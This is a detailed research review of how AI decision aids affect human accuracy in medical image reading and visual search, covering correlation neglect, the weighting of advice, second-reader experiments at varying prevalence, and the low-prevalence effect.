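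The advice still influenced participants' answers. In the researchers' statistical model, the balanced system's advice lowered the odds that a participant would choose dengue over a cold by about a fifth, while the dengue-heavy system's advice raised them by more than half. As the trials went on, participants using the dengue-heavy system also chose dengue more often before seeing its advice. Von Felten and colleagues interpret this as biased advice strengthening base-rate neglect, but they label the analysis exploratory.

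Another explanation is that participants were learning about the sample. In the balanced set the three diseases were equally common, so the stated rarity of dengue was a poor guide to the task. Someone who saw one dengue diagnosis after another could reasonably conclude that dengue was unusually common among these patients. The experiment shows that an aid can change how common people think a disease is. Because the researchers did not vary true prevalence, it does not show that the same aid helps at one prevalence and hurts at another.

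### Counting the same evidence twice

A radiologist and an AI system may agree about an X-ray because both have responded to the same shadow. Treating overlapping evidence as independent is called correlation neglect. Suppose a radiologist's impression justifies multiplying the odds of disease by 8, and an AI alarm rests on exactly the same evidence. At 10% prevalence, the impression raises the chance of disease to 47%, and the alarm should not change it. A radiologist who counts the alarm as new evidence multiplies by 8 again and reaches 88%, which changes the answer from "no" to "yes". At 50% prevalence, the same mistake raises the estimate from 89% to 98%, so the answer stays "yes".

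In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) analyse this mistake when the overlap is partial. They treat evidence as separate cues and measure overlap as the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. In their model, the person adds the evidence from both sources and says "yes" if the total outweighs the starting odds. The following accuracies come from applying their formula to a person and an AI that each have a d′ of 2, with an overlap of three quarters.

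| Prevalence | Person alone | Person who allows for overlap | Person who ignores overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84.1% | 85.7% | 85.7% |
| 10% | 93.0% | 93.5% | 92.5% |

At 50% prevalence, ignoring the overlap doesn't make this person's decisions worse. The starting odds are even, so the answer depends only on which way the total evidence points, and exaggerating its strength makes no difference. At 10%, the evidence also has to outweigh odds of 9 to 1 against a signal, and exaggerated evidence does so too easily. Compared with working alone, the person who ignores overlap makes 22 more hits and 28 more false alarms per 1,000 cases. Someone who considered a miss at least 30% worse than a false alarm would still prefer to have the aid.

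Kong and colleagues prove a more general result about people who ignore overlap completely but know the prevalence. If assistance fails to improve such a person's accuracy at 50% prevalence, it fails at every other prevalence too. An AI therefore does harm in the narrowest range of conditions at 50%, and moving away from 50% can turn a benefit into harm but never harm into a benefit. This holds whether positive cases are rare or very common. It applies to people who add up evidence in this way, not to mechanical rules such as the "both" rule, which lowered accuracy at 50% prevalence and raised it at 10%.

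Even at a signal prevalence of 50%, an AI can worsen the decisions of a person who ignores overlap and gives the AI's evidence full weight, but only if the overlap exceeds one half and the AI is fairly weak. With an overlap of 90%, an AI assisting someone with a d′ of 2 would need a d′ of about 1.8 to help. Giving the AI less weight offers some protection because the person then counts less evidence twice. At half weight, the AI can do harm only if the overlap exceeds three quarters.

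Amin and colleagues find the same threshold of one half for people who estimate a quantity instead of sorting cases into two kinds. They recommend training AI systems to predict what people miss. A system that gets better at recognising what its users already recognise would score higher when tested alone but add little to their decisions.

### Giving the aid too much or too little weight

One way to describe how a person uses advice is with two weights:

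log odds after advice = (weight on AI × AI's evidence) + (weight on self × log odds before advice)

The AI's evidence here is the logarithm of the factor by which its output should change the odds. An ideal user gives both terms a weight of 1 and counts only the information in the AI's output that is new to them.

Giving an AI too much weight can make a person's decisions worse than they would be without it, but underweighting alone cannot. Suppose a person thinks there is a 20% chance that a case is positive, and an alarm should multiply the odds by 3, raising the chance to 43%. Someone who gives the AI a weight of 2 multiplies the odds by 9, reaches 69% and wrongly switches to "yes". Someone who gives it a weight of one half reaches 30% and correctly stays with "no". A person who underweights the AI moves in the right direction but not far enough, so an ideal user would also make every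 switch that this person makes.

This reasoning comes from *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), which uses it to interpret an experiment with 227 professional radiologists. The radiologists read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients and estimated the probability of various abnormalities. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw an AI system's probability estimates, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. Some radiologists read the same patients' X-rays with and without the AI's estimates. The researchers measured accuracy against the average judgment of five experienced chest radiologists.

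By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its estimates moved the radiologists' estimates 18% closer to the AI's but, on average, not significantly closer to the expert standard. Seeing the clinical history reduced their distance from the expert standard by 4%.

The average did not change because gains in some cases offset losses in others. The AI helped when its estimated probability of an abnormality was close to zero and hurt when it was in the middle of the range. It also helped radiologists who were uncertain, but hurt those who had been confident that the abnormality was absent. Agarwal and colleagues compared several models of how the radiologists might have combined the evidence. In the best-fitting model, the radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own a weight of 0.88, and treated the two as independent. Underweighting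 the AI's evidence alone would still have left them better off with the AI, so the researchers attribute the harm to ignoring the overlap between the two sources of evidence.

Ignoring the overlap can even move a person's estimate in the wrong direction. If the AI gives a 30% chance of an abnormality that affects 10% of patients, but usually gives a higher figure for X-rays that look this suspicious to the radiologist, then 30% should make the radiologist less suspicious. A radiologist who ignored the overlap would compare 30% only with the 10% base rate and become more suspicious. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that someone who ignored the overlap would move in the wrong direction in 22.5% of assessments, and in those the AI increased the average error by 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another 25.1%, such a person would move in the right direction without going too far, and the AI reduced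 the error by 0.095. In the remaining 52.4%, where the person might overshoot, the error rose by 0.032, so across all assessments the effects almost cancel out.

If abnormalities were rarer, radiologists would more often be confident that nothing was wrong, and the AI hurt radiologists when they had that confidence. But the AI would also more often give probabilities near zero, and those estimates helped. The experiment did not vary prevalence, so it cannot show which effect would be larger. The outcome would also depend on whether radiologists kept the same weights when they expected fewer abnormalities.

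People can also give an AI far too little weight and still benefit greatly. Kong and colleagues tested their model on data from ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Workers first answered alone and stated their confidence, then answered again after seeing an answer from one of two 2024 language models, GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b. Across 2,199 pairs of answers, accuracy rose from 61% to 82%, even though workers gave the AI only 0.285 of the weight that an ideal user would.

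The strength of the AI's evidence helps explain this. On about 62% of the observations, the AI was either right in every repeated attempt at the question or wrong in every one. Kong and colleagues represent that as log odds of 5.3 in either direction. Workers who called themselves very confident were right 79% of the time, which corresponds to log odds of only 1.3. Even at 0.285 of its proper weight, the AI's evidence in those cases has log odds of about 1.5, enough to outweigh a very confident worker's own judgment.

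Overlap was also small, at an estimated 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. The radiologists gave their AI a similar weight but gained nothing on average. They were looking at the same images as the AI and were much closer to it in ability. The data show that the ChatBench workers took at least some account of overlap, but not how well they allowed for it.

The workers could have gained more from GPT-4o, the stronger model. They reached 85.1% accuracy with it, while the AI alone reached 88.4%. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that chose whichever answer was more likely to be correct, given the worker's confidence and the AI's record on the question. It would have raised accuracy with GPT-4o by 2.6 points but lowered it with Llama by 1.4. One reason for the drop may be that the rule did not use the AI's reasoning, which the workers could read. These results don't bear directly on rare positive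 cases, because a multiple-choice test has no rare class that people are trying to find.

### Combining judgments without giving advice

If people weigh advice badly, an organisation could collect the human and AI judgments separately and combine them by a rule. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examines a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case independently. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides without seeing the AI's answer. This amounts to a majority vote among two people and the AI.

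Berger and colleagues simulated the procedure using 10 existing datasets with more than 41,000 human judgments, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. In all 10, the vote was more accurate than people who received AI advice, by an average of 4.45 percentage points. When the AI correctly contradicted a person's first answer, the person adopted its advice only 34% of the time, while an independent second person sided with the AI 71% of the time. The vote did worse when the AI contradicted a correct first answer. People who saw the wrong advice kept their answer 80% of the time, but the second person chose the correct answer only 47% of the time. The gains were larger than the losses because the AI was right in 77% of all cases.

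The vote uses a second person's judgment in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, so some of its advantage may come from the extra person rather than from keeping the judgments independent.

Berger and colleagues do not test whether the advantage holds when positive cases are rare. Several of their datasets are half positive, including one of the skin cancer sets, the deepfake videos and the headlines from a fact-checking experiment. The vote had a higher hit rate than advice in every dataset, but a higher rate of correct rejections in only half. In a dataset where the vote found more positive cases but also raised more false alarms, the crossover formula implies that advice would be more accurate if prevalence were low enough.

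There is more reason for optimism when the comparison is with one person working alone. If all errors are independent and the two people have the same hit rate H, then voting with an AI whose hit rate is A changes the hit rate by

H(1 − H)(2A − 1)

The same formula gives the change in the false-alarm rate if H and A are false-alarm rates. The vote therefore detects more positive cases than the unaided person if the AI detects more than half of them, and it produces fewer false alarms if the AI gives false alarms on fewer than half of the negative cases. If the AI meets both conditions, the vote is more accurate than the unaided person at every prevalence. With the person and aid from the earlier example, at a neutral human criterion, the hit rate rises from 84.1% to 90.2% and the false-alarm rate falls from 15.9% to 4.0%. Accuracy is 93.1% at 50% prevalence and 95.4% at 10%. One person who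 used the same aid ideally would reach 95.7% at 10% prevalence, but the vote does not require anyone to know how to weigh advice.

These figures depend heavily on the AI and the two readers making independent errors. If the AI and the second reader tend to miss the same faint tumours, they will sometimes outvote a first reader who has found one. An AI with a very conservative criterion could also find fewer than half of the positive cases, and the vote would then lower the hit rate. If positive cases were rare, the extra misses would barely change overall accuracy.

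## Experiments with a simulated second reader at different prevalences

Jeremy Wolfe's Visual Attention Lab, at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, changed the prevalence while people used an aid, which none of the studies in the previous section did. According to the abstract of the grant behind the work, NIH RePORTER's *Prevalence effects in visual research*, AI tools for people who search images have been less effective in use than theory predicts. The lab wanted to know whether low prevalence was part of the reason.

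The lab's task, the Human-AI Collaboration Tester (HAICT), shows an observer an array of coloured shapes on each trial. The observer decides from the predominant colour whether the array is "bad" or "not bad". The software draws the number of shapes of each colour from one of two bell curves, one for bad arrays and one for the rest. The decision stands in for a radiologist's choice of whether to recall a woman after a mammogram, but it needs no medical training, and the researchers can set the prevalence.

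The AI is also simulated. Its d′ and criterion are the same at every prevalence, 2.2 and 0.5, as in the earlier calculations. In the "Second Reader" condition, the observer answers first and gets a message only if the AI's answer differs. The observer can then change or keep the original answer. In the "Baseline" condition, observers work alone.

The term "second reader" comes from radiology, where it usually means another radiologist. According to *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, two radiologists in routine breast screening typically read each mammogram independently, and arbitration settles any disagreement. In HAICT, the observer makes the final decision without arbitration.

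Mass General Brigham reports the results of experiments 3 and 4 in the registration for a later experiment. With the second reader, observers performed better than at Baseline when 50% of the cases were bad and significantly worse when 10% were. The registration does not give the size of either difference.

### How often an objection is right

The aid can affect an answer only by objecting to it, so its value depends on how often its objections are right. We can calculate that rate for the person in the earlier worked example, who has a d′ of 2, a neutral criterion and errors unrelated to the aid's.

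In that example, the aid's objections to "not bad" were right 71% of the time at 50% prevalence, but only 22% of the time at 10%. Its objections to "bad" were right more often when bad cases were rarer, 85% of the time at 10% prevalence compared with 39% at 50%, because more of the person's "bad" answers were false alarms.

The last row of the table is for a person who has moved to the most accurate criterion for 10% prevalence, which is 1.10.

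| Person's criterion | Prevalence | Objections to "not bad" per 200 cases | Share right | Objections to "bad" per 200 cases | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 50% | 16.1 | 71% | 38.1 | 39% |
| Neutral | 10% | 10.6 | 22% | 31.6 | 85% |
| Best for 10% | 10% | 17.5 | 45% | 5.6 | 55% |

Both kinds of objection from this cautious person are right about half the time, so an observer who treated all objections alike would do about as well as chance.

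Wolfe's team gave the aid a conservative criterion so that it would reduce false alarms by questioning doubtful "bad" answers. But with a cautious observer at 10% prevalence, about three quarters of the aid's objections are to "not bad" answers, because the observer rarely says "bad". With a neutral observer at the same prevalence, only a quarter of the objections are to "not bad" answers.

### Which objections people accept

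The outcome depends on which objections the observer accepts. Objections to "not bad" are often wrong at low prevalence, but that does not fully explain the reversal. A neutral observer who accepted every objection at 10% prevalence would be copying the aid, and accuracy would rise from 84.1% to 92.3%. The next table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Observer accepts | Neutral, 50% prevalence | Neutral, 10% prevalence | Best criterion, 10% prevalence |
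|---|---|---|---|
| All objections to "not bad", none to "bad" | +3.5 | −3.0 | −0.9 |
| All objections to "bad", none to "not bad" | −4.0 | +11.2 | +0.3 |
| All objections | −0.6 | +8.2 | −0.7 |

Only the top row changes from a benefit at 50% prevalence to a loss at 10%. If the reversal in experiments 3 and 4 was in accuracy, a simple explanation is that observers were more willing to change an answer to "bad" on the aid's advice than to change it away from "bad". That would be natural in a task about finding bad cases, but the registration does not report how often observers accepted each kind of objection.

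Observers could also have done much better than any row of the table by considering how sure they were of their first answer. For the cautious person, objections to "not bad" are right 45% of the time overall. If this person accepts them only when the evidence is above −0.19, the best cut-off after an alarm at this prevalence, the accepted objections are right 76% of the time and the rejected ones only 18%. Treating objections to "bad" the same way gives the 95.7% accuracy calculated earlier for ideal use of the aid. Amin and colleagues show in general that advice cannot hurt on average if a person weighs it correctly, so the significant loss at 10% prevalence suggests that observers were using the aid badly or that having it changed how they worked.

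Observers who expect a second reader to catch their mistakes may take less care over their first answers. They would then do worse even if they handled all of the second reader's objections sensibly. Researchers could check this by comparing first answers in the Second Reader condition with answers in the Baseline condition. If the first answers were just as good, the harm must come from how observers respond to objections. Wolfe's team did not include this comparison in the analyses it planned for its next prevalence experiment.

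### Experiment 7

In experiment 7, the team tested 12 observers at prevalences of 10%, 33%, 67% and 90%. Each observer completed eight blocks in random order, one with the second reader and one without at each prevalence. Each block had 20 practice trials and 200 test trials, for a total of 1,600 test trials per observer. Observers saw a summary of their performance after every block, and after blocks with the second reader they answered three questions about how useful the AI had been. The team planned to check whether these opinions varied with measures such as d′ and PPV.

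Observers received feedback throughout because feedback strengthens the low-prevalence effect. But rarity can also make people less cautious. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *project 2 example feedback x prevalence using dermatology stimuli* describes an earlier study in which people judged whether dots on a scale from blue to purple were blue. As blue dots became rarer, people became more willing to call ambiguous dots blue.

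The team registered three hypotheses:

1. Observers' criteria would become more conservative as prevalence fell.
2. A plot of z(hit rate) against z(false-alarm rate) would have a slope of 1, as the equal-width model of signal detection theory predicts.
3. The second reader would be less effective at low prevalence, because the PPV of its comments would be low.

The reason given for the third hypothesis covers only some of the aid's comments. PPV concerns only "bad" calls, so it applies when the aid objects to an answer of "not bad". When the aid objects to an answer of "bad", it is making a "not bad" call, and those calls become more reliable as prevalence falls.

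The following figures are for a person with a d′ of 2 who uses the most accurate criterion at each prevalence.

| Prevalence | Objections to "not bad" that are right | Objections to "bad" that are right | Accuracy of person alone | Accuracy of aid alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 55% | 93.0% | 92.3% |
| 33% | 65% | 45% | 85.6% | 87.3% |
| 67% | 76% | 33% | 85.6% | 79.8% |
| 90% | 82% | 17% | 93.0% | 74.8% |

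The 90% condition is a useful test of how observers respond to the aid, because an observer who accepted only its objections to "not bad" would gain about one percentage point, while one who accepted every objection would lose 18. A large loss at 90% would also show that low prevalence is not the only problem. The aid's criterion of 0.5 maximizes accuracy for an aid working alone at 25% prevalence, and it becomes less suitable as prevalence moves away from 25% in either direction.

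Wolfe's team posted results to the trial registry on 20 January 2026. The copy of the registry entry on the website Syfrah (2022, since updated) gives that date and defines the outcomes but contains no result values. A search did not find them elsewhere, so Experiment 7 cannot yet serve as evidence for or against the reversal.

### How strong the evidence is

Experiments 3 and 4 are the most direct evidence for the reversal because the researchers changed the prevalence while keeping the aid's d′ and criterion the same. But the registration describes the results in only two sentences. It describes a sample of 12 observers as consistent with the team's previous sample sizes, and does not make clear whether the same people worked at both prevalences.

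Suppose all 12 observers used the best criterion for 10% prevalence and accepted every objection to "not bad". With 200 trials per condition, the expected loss of accuracy would be 0.9 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.8 points even if the observers were identical, so the experiment would usually miss the loss. If they all used a neutral criterion, the expected loss would be 3.0 points, with a standard error of about 1.1, and the experiment would probably detect it. The significant result may therefore mean that observers had not fully adjusted to the low prevalence, or that the aid harmed them in some further way. The measured loss could also be an overestimate, because a small experiment is more likely to reach significance when chance exaggerates the effect.

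The meaning of "performance" is also unclear. The plan for experiment 7 lists accuracy first, then d′ and the criterion. The registry entry that Syfrah copies has d′ and the criterion as its primary outcomes, and describes d′ as the measure of "the level of performance on a task". If accuracy fell in experiments 3 and 4, observers may have said "bad" too often at 10% prevalence. A fall in d′ would be harder to explain, because for both the neutral and the cautious person in the calculations above, accepting any fixed share of each kind of objection would raise d′ or lower it by less than 0.1. A larger fall would suggest that observers took less care over their first answers or tended to accept the wrong objections.

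A fall in d′ would also be hard to detect in any one person, because the standard error of d′ is about 0.36 for a cautious observer in a block with 10% prevalence.

These calculations also assume independent errors, and the registration does not explain how the software selects the cases that the simulated AI gets wrong. Suppose the person and the aid tended to miss the same bad cases, so that the aid caught half as many of the person's misses, while its false alarms stayed independent. For the neutral person, the share of the aid's objections to "not bad" that were right would fall from 71% to 56% at 50% prevalence, and from 22% to 12% at 10% prevalence.

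Some of the harm may have occurred because the experimenters kept the aid's criterion fixed. At 10% prevalence, an aid with a d′ of 2.2 working alone is most accurate when its criterion is about 1.0. With that criterion, 65% of its objections to a cautious person's "not bad" answers would be right, instead of 45%. Keeping the criterion fixed makes the experiment easier to interpret, and it resembles a hospital using an aid that its developer tuned on an enriched test set. But the results do not show that an aid adjusted for low prevalence would also do harm.

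The observers were members of the public judging coloured shapes, and experts may respond to an aid differently. *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026) used a similar sequence with clinicians, who assessed patients for disease of the larynx (voice box) first without help and then after seeing a card with an AI system's output. Of 800 assessments, 99 changed from wrong to right and 43 from right to wrong, so accuracy rose from 49.8% to 56.8%. The AI alone was 71.4% accurate on the same patients.

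That study did not vary prevalence, but its results for precancerous and malignant lesions allow a rough estimate of the crossover prevalence. These lesions were present in 128 of the 800 assessments, or 16%. After seeing the card, the clinicians' hit rate rose from 53.9% to 75.0% and their false-alarm rate from 9.4% to 11.9%, which gave 27 more hits and 17 more false alarms. By the crossover formula, the same changes would lower accuracy at prevalences below about 11%. This figure is very uncertain because the data are also compatible with no rise in false alarms, in which case the card would help at every prevalence. Clinicians might also respond differently to the card if they knew that lesions were rarer. Because a missed cancer is usually much worse than a false alarm, a card that slightly lowered accuracy could still be worth using.

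The HAICT task also leaves out one reason rare targets are hard to find. Besides making people more cautious, low prevalence leads them to stop searching sooner, according to NIH RePORTER. HAICT observers judge the overall colour of an array, so there is no small target to overlook. A radiologist can miss a tumour without looking at it, and an aid that marks the location may then provide new evidence.

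## Laboratory searches for rare cancers, with and without computer marks

The low-prevalence effect can be large when people search an image for a small target. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in 2005 with a task that *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes as artificial baggage screening. Observers missed 7% of targets at 50% prevalence, 16% at 10% and 30% at 1%, according to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022).

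*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that the effect occurs in radiologists, airport screeners and drivers looking for hazards, as well as in students in laboratories. Cancer is rarer in screening than targets are in most experiments. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* gives a rate of three or four cases per 1,000 women screened in North America.

Wolfe's observers were still more willing to report a target than someone who cared only about accuracy would be. If their criterion was neutral at 50% prevalence, their 7% miss rate there implies a d′ of 2.95. By the equal-width formulas, the most accurate observer with that d′ would miss 23% of targets at 10% prevalence and 53% at 1%.

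### Why people miss rare targets

Most of the evidence suggests that observers adopt a stricter criterion at low prevalence. Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each of a prevalence of 1% to 30% with one near 50%. At the lower prevalence, the criterion was on average 1.80 standard deviations more conservative (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). These standard deviations describe differences between observers, so 1.80 is not a distance on the evidence scale used in earlier calculations. The difference in d′ was only 0.13 standard deviations and not statistically significant.

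The true shift in criterion may be smaller. Small studies tended to report larger shifts, and Caruso and colleagues could obtain usable data for fewer than half of about 140 eligible comparisons. They think selective publication is unlikely to explain the whole effect, and they expect nearly all future studies to find a shift in the same direction.

A steady d′ also does not prove that people search equally well at both prevalences. In search tasks, the standard formula can overstate d′ when people become more cautious about reporting a target, which could hide a drop in performance.

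Such a loss could come from ending the search too soon. Wolfe and Van Wert proposed that low prevalence changes both how much evidence people need before saying "yes" and how long they search before saying "no". *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* supports this with eye tracking, reporting that people look at fewer objects and say "no" faster when targets are rare. In radiology, according to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, the radiologist never looked at the area around the cancer in more than a third of missed cases. Incomplete search is therefore important, but radiologists also look at many cancers and dismiss them.

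*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) reviews attempted remedies and notes that making people respond more slowly does little to help. Kunar's 2022 review found that the low prevalence effect persists when people can correct their answers, so the misses are not just accidental presses by people used to pressing "no".

Boredom may also contribute. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, analysed data from 60 people who each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of displays for one group and 50% for the other, and nobody received feedback. After a quarter of the displays, participants said whether they had been thinking about the search or something else. They missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and the statistical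 model that best predicted misses included mind wandering but not prevalence.

Dewis and colleagues think prevalence acts partly through mind wandering and partly directly, a more cautious conclusion than their title suggests. Mind wandering cannot explain why people give up early, because it made correct "no" answers slower, while low prevalence makes them faster. It also increased false alarms, which low prevalence usually reduces.

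The self-reports may be unreliable too. Participants cannot know in advance whether a display will contain a T, so their minds should wander equally often on displays with and without one. Yet low prevalence clearly increased reported mind wandering only on displays with a T. Some participants may have inferred from just having found the target that they had been concentrating.

### What people learn from feedback

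In Caruso and colleagues' analysis, the criterion shift was 0.97 standard deviations larger in studies where people learned after every trial whether they were right than in studies without feedback. When targets are rare, most of this feedback confirms that "no" was correct, so people learn to expect "no". Summaries after each block of trials had no reliable effect, but all six comparisons that used them came from one publication.

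Without feedback, the low-prevalence effect can disappear or reverse. Mass General Brigham's *PROJECT 2 EXAMPLE* describes a study that collected over 300,000 judgements of skin lesions at 20% and 50% prevalence. Caruso and colleagues report that people were significantly more cautious with feedback than without it, and that low prevalence made people slightly more willing to say "cancer" when they got no feedback. Since radiologists rarely find out immediately whether they were right, experiments with constant feedback may overstate how large the effect is in practice.

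*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students classified white blood cells as cancerous "blasts" or other cells. The experimenters told students the prevalence before each block but gave no feedback during the main task. At 10% prevalence, students missed 51.1% of blasts on average. Majority votes among seven students missed slightly more, because a vote cannot correct cases that most voters get wrong.

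False feedback can instead make people more willing to report cancer. Kunar and colleagues asked 60 untrained people to search mammograms at 4% prevalence. They told one group that most people missed 20% of cancers but that its members were missing about 40%. This group missed fewer cancers than a group without feedback but gave more false alarms, and d′ did not differ significantly. In another experiment, false feedback about both kinds of error increased false alarms without reducing misses.

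### What this leaves for an aid to correct

Observers miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare (the low-prevalence effect), so an aid has a larger share left to catch. But the aid's alarms are also least likely to be right when targets are rare. The table uses the miss rates from Wolfe's 2005 experiment and assumes that observers correctly said "no" to every case without a target. It also assumes a hypothetical aid that gives an alarm on 70% of the missed targets and 5% of the cases without a target.

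| Prevalence | Targets missed per 1,000 cases | Missed targets the aid flags | Aid's false alarms | Alarms that are right | Alarms that would be right if people always missed 7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35 | 24.5 | 25.0 | 49% | 49% |
| 10% | 16 | 11.2 | 45.0 | 20% | 10% |
| 1% | 3 | 2.1 | 49.5 | 4% | 1% |

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. As a result, the aid's alarms are right twice as often at 10% prevalence, and about four times as often at 1%, as they would be if the miss rate stayed at 7%. But as prevalence falls, the number of targets falls faster than the miss rate rises. At 1% prevalence, a person who accepted every alarm would find about two more targets per 1,000 cases and make about 50 more false alarms.

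### Marks on the mammogram

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious areas on medical images. Kunar tested when people should see these marks, using participants with no training in reading mammograms. To make the test images with cancers, Kunar digitally added real cancers to normal mammograms.

Each condition had 1,000 images, 100 of them with a cancer. The simulated CAD marked 60 of the cancers correctly, marked the wrong place on 20 images with cancer, and left the other 20 unmarked. It also marked 225 of the 900 normal images. Participants knew the marks could be wrong and received no feedback.

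In the first experiment, 19 people saw marks automatically in one condition. In the other, they answered first and could then ask to see any mark, which they did on only 34% of images. The second experiment, with 20 people, again had a condition with automatic marks, but in the other condition people always saw the marks after giving a first answer.

| Experiment | When marks appeared | Misses | False alarms |
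|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Automatically | 26% | 30% |
| 1 | On request | 32% | 17% |
| 2 | Automatically | 29% | No significant difference |
| 2 | Always, after a first answer | 21% | No significant difference |

If the averages from the first experiment apply to all 1,000 images, automatic marks led to six more hits and 117 more false alarms than marks on request. A miss would have to be about 20 times as bad as a false alarm for automatic marks to be the better choice. But many participants barely looked at the images. Kunar discarded 14.3% of the data because answers came too quickly or too slowly, and many took less than a fifth of a second.

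Showing CAD marks after people give a first answer looks better, since it reduced misses without a detectable rise in false alarms. The improvement came from images where CAD had marked the wrong place. When the mark was correct, people missed more cancers if they saw it after answering (11%) than if it appeared automatically (6%).

Kunar's text does not give exact miss rates for the cancers that CAD failed to mark correctly, but the other results allow an estimate. With automatic marks, people missed about 41% to 64% of these cancers, depending on how the overall average weights the different kinds of image. When people saw the marks after giving a first answer, they missed between 26% and 36%.

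People may not have found these extra cancers themselves. They took about 1.3 seconds over their first answer and only half a second over the second, so they probably did not search the image again. Kunar suggests they trusted the mark as a sign that they had missed something. Participants did not have to say where the cancer was, so a person who mistook the wrongly marked spot for a cancer still scored a hit. In a clinic, further tests after such a mistake might examine the wrong place.

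Kunar also cites eye-tracking work by Du-Crow and colleagues, who found that people looked at less of an image in their first search when they knew CAD would follow. Like the second-reader experiments, this supports the possibility that an aid can make people's first answers worse.

### When reliance becomes over-reliance

In Kunar's experiments, people missed the fewest cancers when the mark was correct and the most when there was no mark. They also gave more false alarms on normal images that had a mark. Anyone who used an informative aid sensibly would show the same pattern, though Kunar calls it over-reliance.

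At 10% prevalence, the ideal user in the earlier worked example misses 12% of the positive cases that the aid flags and 76% of those it does not. Without the aid, the same user would miss 54% of positive cases at their most accurate cut-off. The aid makes the user more accurate overall, even though it makes them miss more of the positive cases it does not flag.

To show that people trust an aid too much, researchers therefore need evidence that people would have made better decisions overall without it, or with less trust in it. A gap between performance with right and wrong marks is not enough. Kunar's 2022 experiments had no unaided condition, so researchers can use them to compare ways of presenting marks, but not to tell whether any of them was better than having no marks.

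They also used a single prevalence. Kunar describes experiments from 2020 in which Drew, Guthrie and Reback varied prevalence while people searched for a T among Ls. Incorrect marks did more harm when targets were rare, and letting people ask for marks reduced the harm. At low prevalence, a larger share of an aid's alarms are false, and these results suggest that people may also handle its mistakes worse.

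### Messages instead of marks

A bright box on a mammogram draws the eye and can cover the tissue beneath it. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, tested whether people would depend less on a written message beside the image than on a box. Volunteers from a university panel each judged 300 mammograms, 30 of them with a cancer. The simulated aid flagged 20 of the 30 cancers and 90 of the 270 normal images.

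| Experiment | Participants | Message on flagged images | Message on other images | Average share of images called positive | Average PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | "Cancer Present" | None | 16.7% | 67.6% |
| 2 | 39 | "Cancer Likely" | None | 16.5% | 61.0% |
| 3 | 38 | "Cancer Present" | "Cancer Absent" | 15.5% | 64.6% |
| 4 | 36 | "Cancer Likely" | "Cancer Not Likely" | 16.9% | 61.6% |

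Participants missed the fewest cancers in Experiment 1. False alarms, PPV and the share of images called positive did not differ significantly between the experiments. The average participant gave false alarms on at least 6% to 8% of normal images, depending on the experiment, since the rate would be that high even if they had found every cancer.

The PPV figures are misleadingly high because they are averages across people. In Experiment 1, the average person called about 50 images positive, and at most 30 of those could have had cancer, so at most about 60% of the whole group's positive calls can have been right. A few people who called many images positive would pull this overall rate below the average PPV.

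The aid's mistakes still affected people's decisions. They raised more false alarms on normal images that it flagged, and overall they missed more of the cancers that it didn't flag. This difference in misses was larger when the aid gave a message on every image than when it gave one only on flagged images, perhaps because an explicit "Cancer Absent" discouraged people from searching further. People had good reason to trust that message more than "Cancer Present", since it was right 95% of the time, compared with 18%, but it also appeared on a third of the images with cancer.

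The results on wording are harder to interpret. Stating that a cancer was "present" rather than "likely" increased the difference between flagged and unflagged cancers, but it was also associated with better discrimination. In Experiment 2, people missed more cancers when they saw "Cancer Likely" than when they saw no message. Patterson and Kunar could not explain this result, which did not recur in Experiment 4. The advantage in Experiment 1 therefore needs to be replicated, preferably with an unaided comparison group.

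### Telling people how accurate the aid is

Information about an aid's accuracy might help people who give it the wrong weight. Kunar, Montana and Watson (2024) tested this in *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search* with 645 online participants, 44 of whom had no aid. Each participant judged 200 mammograms, 12 of which showed a cancer (6% prevalence). The aid correctly marked 33%, 67% or 83% of the cancers, depending on the group, and always put false marks on 25% of the normal images. Only some groups knew what share of the cancers the aid would mark correctly.

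Telling people this figure increased false alarms and lowered d′ and PPV, while misses stayed about the same. Adding false alarms without adding hits lowers accuracy at any prevalence below 100%, so this harm does not depend on a crossover.

People may have mistaken an aid's hit rate for its PPV, but that does not explain the results well. The aid that marked 83% of cancers made 58 marks, of which only 10 (17%) were on a cancer, so anyone who made this mistake would trust its marks far too much. However, false alarms rose with the aids that marked 33% and 67% of cancers but not with the one that marked 83%.

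Another possibility is that people stopped using the aid when they knew it was poor. People who used the 33% aid without knowing this gave fewer false alarms than people with no aid, perhaps because an unmarked image seemed safe. People who were told that the aid missed most cancers had less reason to trust an unmarked image, and their false-alarm rate did not differ significantly from that of the unaided group. Telling people about the aid's accuracy may therefore have removed a benefit of the aid rather than made them perform worse than they would have alone.

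Compared with working unaided, none of the aids significantly reduced misses. The 83% aid improved d′ with or without disclosure, but it did not significantly improve the other measures.

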